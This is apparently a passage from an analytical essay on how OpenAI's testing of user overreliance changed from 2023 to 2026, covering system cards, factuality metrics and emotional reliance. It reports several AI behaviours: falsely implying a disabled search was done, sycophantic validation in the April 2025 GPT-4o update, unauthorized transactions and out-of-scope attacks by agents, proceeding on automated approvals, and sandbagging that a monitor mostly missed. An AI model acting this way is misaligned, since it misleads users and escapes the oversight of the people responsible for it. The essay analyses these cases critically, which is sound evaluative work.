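One argument for a separate category is that emotional reliance may affect many people even though they are a small share of users. Some people show frequent signs of attachment, and heavy use is associated with loneliness and dependence. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported that experts warned chatbots can encourage emotional dependency and reinforce harmful thinking, particularly in people with a history of mental health problems. Better factual accuracy would do little to help someone who no longer sees their friends.

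OpenAI also faced lawsuits. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) said that a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The lawsuits don't establish that ChatGPT caused the harm, but they gave the company a legal as well as a moral reason to write down what its model should do.

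More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on its approach, according to the company. Their work gave OpenAI a more constructive reason for a separate category, which let it turn their advice into training examples and check whether the next model followed it. The GPT-4o card's general promise of further study had provided no standard for such a check.

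Attached users most often object that the rule is paternalistic. In a comment on *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a reader signing as Starling wrote that such users were "adults with agency" who took part in these relationships knowingly, and that age checks could address specific risks without limiting everyone. The objection gets some support from OpenAI's stated wish to avoid paternalism and its 2024 acknowledgment that lonely people might benefit.

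OpenAI can reply that the rule restricts the model and leaves users free to feel what they like. An adult may talk to ChatGPT every evening and get a friendly answer, but the model must not tell them that their friends don't understand them. This reply is good for the clearest cases, because hardly anyone needs a product that discourages them from seeing other people. It is weaker for an adult who knowingly wants an exclusive fictional romance and has a full life outside it. The trial with MIT didn't show that such a relationship would harm this person, and they can't opt out of the rule because it has root authority.

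It is also hard to decide where healthy use ends. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, but a model's only evidence is the conversation, which can't establish whether someone who writes every night also spends time with their family. When clinicians judged responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

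A good reply can also be worded much like a bad one. In an example OpenAI approves, the model tells a user, "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud". In the Model Spec, OpenAI rejects a reply to a lonely user that includes "You know I'm always here for you". The rest of each reply explains the difference, since the first goes on to say that the user deserves connection with other people, while the second says that talking to the user makes the model happy. But a grader has to decide how much of that context is enough.

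One answer is that OpenAI can judge a reply without diagnosing the user. A reply claiming that the model understands someone better than their friends do is bad whether or not that person is isolated. Extreme cases like this are easy to grade, but borderline replies are harder, so a difference of a few points between two models may depend on where OpenAI separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.

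The third objection is that OpenAI evaluates its own models. It writes the policy, selects the conversations and builds the automated grader. It also uses the same detailed guides to train the model and track its performance, so a model may learn to satisfy the guides without becoming better for users. The company also benefits when people use ChatGPT more, and heavier use was the behavior most consistently associated with dependence in the trial.

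OpenAI has published unflattering results, including the August model's 0.507 and GPT-Live-1's 0.82. It also had clinicians compare the models, though it recruited them itself. Phang and colleagues released the instructions for their emotional classifiers, so other researchers can run the classifiers on other conversations. But outsiders can't rerun the emotional reliance test without its conversations and grader.

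Even an independent grader would judge only text. Researchers could test whether the October 2025 changes reduced dependence by randomly assigning people to the August or October model for a few months, then comparing the two groups on the dependence scale that Fang and colleagues used. OpenAI had the partners, the questionnaire and both models, but has reported no such trial.

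## Which parts of the 2023 category does OpenAI still test?

OpenAI still tests its models for factual errors, false reports of completed work and actions taken without approval. Its system cards from August and September 2026 include results on all three, but none on whether users notice mistakes, supervise the model well or lose skills.

The table tracks the five parts of the 2023 section on overreliance across five cards: GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4V (September 2023), GPT-4o (August 2024), the GPT-5.6 update (August 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). "Last appearance" means the latest of these cards to cover the subject, even if OpenAI uses different words for it.

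| Part of the 2023 section | Current test | Last appearance |
|---|---|---|
| False confidence | Factual errors, false reports of completed work, concealed uncertainty | GPT-6 Astra |
| User vigilance | None | GPT-4o |
| Human oversight | Whether agents ask for approval and respect restrictions | GPT-6 Astra |
| Use outside one's expertise | Quality of answers to medical, legal and financial questions | GPT-6 Astra (health only) |
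| Loss of skills | None | GPT-4 |

OpenAI's use of the word "overreliance" declined sooner than its attention to the subject. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI still mentioned "over-reliance and dependence", but only in a passage on tools and memory. The safety, health and hallucination sections of the two 2026 cards mention emotional reliance but not overreliance.

### The same hazard under other names

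GPT-4V was the version of GPT-4 that could interpret images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) never uses the word "overreliance", but it covers every part of the 2023 section except loss of skills.

Much of its evidence comes from Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision. Be My Eyes used GPT-4V to describe photos from users' phones. Its test group grew from nearly 200 people to 16,000, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers worried that the model made basic errors with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence". One reported that the model had very confidently described a menu item that wasn't there.

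Many of these users can't compare the description with the photo, so telling them to look more carefully would do little good. Be My Eyes told them not to rely on the tool for specific tasks, such as reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. It also let them switch to a human volunteer who could check the answer, which is a better response to overreliance than a general reminder. But OpenAI did not report how often testers asked for a check or acted on a false description.

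OpenAI measured GPT-4V's refusals and its accuracy on tasks such as identifying people and solving CAPTCHAs. Red teamers with medical training found that the model sometimes misread scans, for example by confusing the patient's left and right. OpenAI concluded that the model was not fit for any medical function.

### How OpenAI measures factual errors

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes the most detailed factuality test in the five cards. OpenAI used three sets of prompts:

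- prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations that involve many factual claims
- conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions, which OpenAI calls "high stakes"

A language model with web access checked the answers for factual errors. OpenAI reported the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one error.

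These two rates can move differently. Suppose each response makes 20 claims, and each claim has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The share of responses with an error is then

1 − 0.90²⁰ ≈ 88 percent.

If the error rate per claim falls by 60 percent, from 10 percent to 4 percent, the share of 20-claim responses with at least one error falls by only 36 percent, from about 88 percent to about 56 percent (1 − 0.96²⁰). A user who wants one fact gets the full improvement, but someone who needs every line of a contract summary to be right benefits much less.

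GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60 percent lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, on all three prompt sets. The rates for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna were more than 60 percent lower on high-stakes prompts and about 30 percent lower on the other two sets. OpenAI chose prompts on which models were likely to hallucinate, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The grader could also miss an error that many websites repeat.

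Shorter answers make fewer claims, which may explain part of any improvement per response. On HealthBench, a set of health questions in the same card, Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, compared with 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The rate per claim is less sensitive to length, so it is useful to publish both rates.

If users ask the same number of questions and wrong answers fall by 60 percent, the formula for accepted errors gives the same total as before only if users accept 2.5 times as large a share of the wrong answers. Users who already accepted more than 40 percent of wrong answers would end up with fewer accepted errors even if they now accepted all of them.

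### Errors that users had already caught

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported factuality results only for conversations users had flagged. It measured whether the model made any factual error and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second, especially when it had little time to reason.

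The second measure shows whether OpenAI has fixed a known mistake. But the set has the same weakness as the flagged answers OpenAI used to train GPT-4, since users flag only the errors they notice. The grader can find unnoticed errors in the new answers, but the set still favors subjects on which users can catch mistakes. The high-stakes set in the August card didn't depend on users' flags, so it was better suited to finding errors that a layperson would miss.

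### Guessing

A model can make fewer errors and still guess too often when it lacks the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index…* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly.

The 59 percent is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the other 40. It will give about 24 wrong answers and decline to answer about 16 times. A better model that gets 80 right and guesses at the same rate will give about 12 wrong answers, half as many, even though it is no more likely to decline when it doesn't know the answer.

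The result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's 60 percent reduction, which also concerned a different model and different questions. It is still poor for users who depend on the model to signal when they should look elsewhere. In the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks no answer above a wrong answer, even a hedged one.

### False reports about the work

OpenAI now also tests for false confidence about what the model has done. In one test, OpenAI gave a model a task that normally requires a web search but disabled the search tool. The model failed if its final message didn't acknowledge the problem. In an updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8 percent of the time at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra failed 1.6 percent.

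Users would find this kind of error hard to catch by reading the answer, because a stock price from memory looks just like one from a search. OpenAI ran the test without the instructions it normally uses in its own products to prevent such deception. The rates in ChatGPT should therefore be lower, but the difference between the two models is still too large to dismiss.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used a monitor to flag misbehavior. Minor misbehavior in such work often involves overstating confidence or success. The monitor flagged lower-severity problems of any kind in 13.62 percent of tasks with Astra and 19.46 percent with Sol. Concealed uncertainty was among the problems flagged less often with Astra.

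OpenAI connects these tests to supervision, arguing that a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise. This is close to the 2023 concern about inadequate oversight. Honest reports make supervision easier, but people may still not read them.

### The sycophancy incident

A sycophantic model can reinforce overreliance by confirming users' mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days.

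The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

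In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A thread on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

In May, OpenAI explained more fully how this could happen. During reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought sometimes favored agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

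Several checks before the launch failed to stop it. Automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time but had no test for it in the release process. It decided to trust the users' response and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

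The trial with users is particularly relevant to overreliance because it did measure people. It recorded their ratings, preferences and patterns of use, but these don't measure whether they were right to trust an answer. Someone who gets bad advice that agrees with them may give it a thumbs-up, so the model may score better the more users overrely on it.

OpenAI also acknowledged that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Overreliance can occur without a malicious user. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block launches.

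OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch. When it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on prompts designed to elicit them. The test didn't measure whether flattery changed anyone's mind.

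The safety, health and hallucination sections of the two 2026 cards include no sycophancy score. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy, since it said in March 2026 that it had targeted tests. Those sections also don't give a factual error rate that would have stopped either launch, so readers can't tell how OpenAI applies its promise.

### Approval by users and by other models

The Astra card presents confirmation steps as a way to prevent misbehavior by AI agents, which can act in other programs on a user's behalf, rather than as a remedy for users who supervise badly. The agent receives a policy that specifies when to pause for the user's approval, for instance before making a purchase or sending certain messages. OpenAI tested agents with and without this policy in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

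| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. Astra made far fewer to begin with, so it had less to gain.

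The workplace test measures whether the agent stays within its authority, but not whether the user makes a good decision when asked for approval. If someone approves the wrong flight without reading the details, the purchase counts as authorized. The Model Spec recognizes that people can get used to confirming everything, but the test doesn't measure this.

A request for approval also works only if someone replies. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult hacking problems in a simulation, where it often tried to attack targets outside its assignment. Astra asked the user for permission to take certain actions in 81 percent of cases, but in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its reasoning sometimes identified those messages as automated.

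Some of the oversight no longer depends on users. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review certain commands and block those it considers unsafe. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misbehavior whenever it uses tools. Automated review isn't subject to fatigue, but it can still miss things. When OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a coding test and avoid detection, the first layer of the monitor caught it 2.1 percent of the time. The test was designed to be hostile, but the result is a reason not to treat automated review as a full replacement for an attentive person.

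The need for oversight may increase as agents work alone for longer. On September 29, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents based on Astra that handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message or Slack. In one test, a dot had to infer what it was allowed to do as its permissions changed from task to task. When OpenAI doubled the number of intervening tasks from five to ten, the share of test runs with a moderate violation rose from 8.6 to 19.7 percent. None of the violations was severe. But people use such agents to avoid watching every step, so they are less likely to notice when one exceeds its permissions.

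### Health advice and lost skills

OpenAI's response to people using models outside their expertise has changed most clearly in health. In 2023 it said GPT-4V was unfit for any medical function. In August 2026, after GPT-5.6 improved on OpenAI's health tests, the company hoped the results would mean "wider access to trustworthy health intelligence for all users".

Scores on HealthBench Professional, which tests tasks for clinicians, improved substantially, from 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant to 54.0 for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Better answers help people who can't judge them, and a warning to consult a professional may be useless to someone who can't afford to see one. But a model with the same score could have different consequences for doctors and patients, because a doctor might notice a dangerous suggestion that a patient might follow.

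Patients may also fail to notice what an answer leaves out. GPT-6 Sol's HealthBench answers were about 45 percent shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and its score was lower, at 53.2 compared with 57.0. OpenAI attributed the drop to lower coverage of details in the grading rubrics. It adjusts scores for length because long answers have more chances to satisfy a rubric, but these answers were shorter than the range used to calculate the adjustment, so the drop may not mean the advice became less useful. To find out, OpenAI would have to check whether patients missed anything they needed.

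OpenAI has no comparable test for loss of skills. In their sections on teenagers, both 2026 cards mention skills only as something AI can help young people develop. OpenAI can't measure this part of the 2023 category by grading answers, because even a perfect answer can take away someone's chance to practice.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI also does not track overreliance under its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for dealing with AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. In August 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The categories in the two 2026 cards are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

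This omission is understandable, because the framework concerns what a model enables someone to do or could do by itself, whereas overreliance depends on how people respond to the model. Overreliance also usually does little harm in any one case. But small errors can add up, and in 2023 OpenAI warned that banks relying on the same model might create a systemic risk.

Under the 2024 rules, OpenAI could not release a model with a high risk score in any of the framework's categories until safeguards had lowered the score to medium. The 2026 cards also give numerical thresholds for many of the biological tests but none for the factuality tests.

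Some of the 2024 framework tests involved people. To study biological threats, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with the internet, GPT-4o or a version of GPT-4o that didn't refuse. To study persuasion, it compared how AI-written and human-written material changed participants' political opinions. OpenAI could use the same kind of trial to measure how often people accept wrong answers from different models.

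### How OWASP and NIST classify it

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, has made a similar change. Its 2023 list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models had an entry called "Overreliance". The 2025 list replaced it with "Misinformation", which is mainly about false output and discusses overreliance as something that makes that output more harmful.

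The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put false output and over-reliance in separate categories in its 2024 risk profile for generative AI. "Confabulation" covers confidently stated false content, and "human-AI configuration" includes automation bias, over-reliance and emotional entanglement with AI systems. An organization that follows the profile therefore has to consider its users even if its model rarely makes things up. But the profile is voluntary, and listing over-reliance as a risk doesn't provide a way to measure it.

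### Two ways to read the change

On a favorable reading, OpenAI replaced a vague hazard with problems it could measure and fix. The 2023 definition set no threshold for excessive trust, so no model could clearly fail. Hiding a broken search tool is a clear failure, and OpenAI can compare successive models on it. The sycophancy incident supports this view. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk before the April launch, but without a test, the discussion didn't prevent the incident.

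The less favorable reading is that testing only a model's outputs doesn't show how many errors users accept. Suppose one model makes ten obvious errors in 100 answers, and users catch six of them. A second model makes five subtle errors in 100 answers, and users catch none. The second model does better on a factuality test, but its users accept five errors, while the first model's users accept four.

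*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a revised version of the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues, describes one way to look for the harm itself. The researchers searched for overreliance in 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database. They counted a case only if three language models all agreed that it involved overreliance, and one of the researchers validated the models' ratings. This method takes little effort and finds harm that tests of outputs would miss, but it can't measure how often such harm occurs, and it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed or reported.
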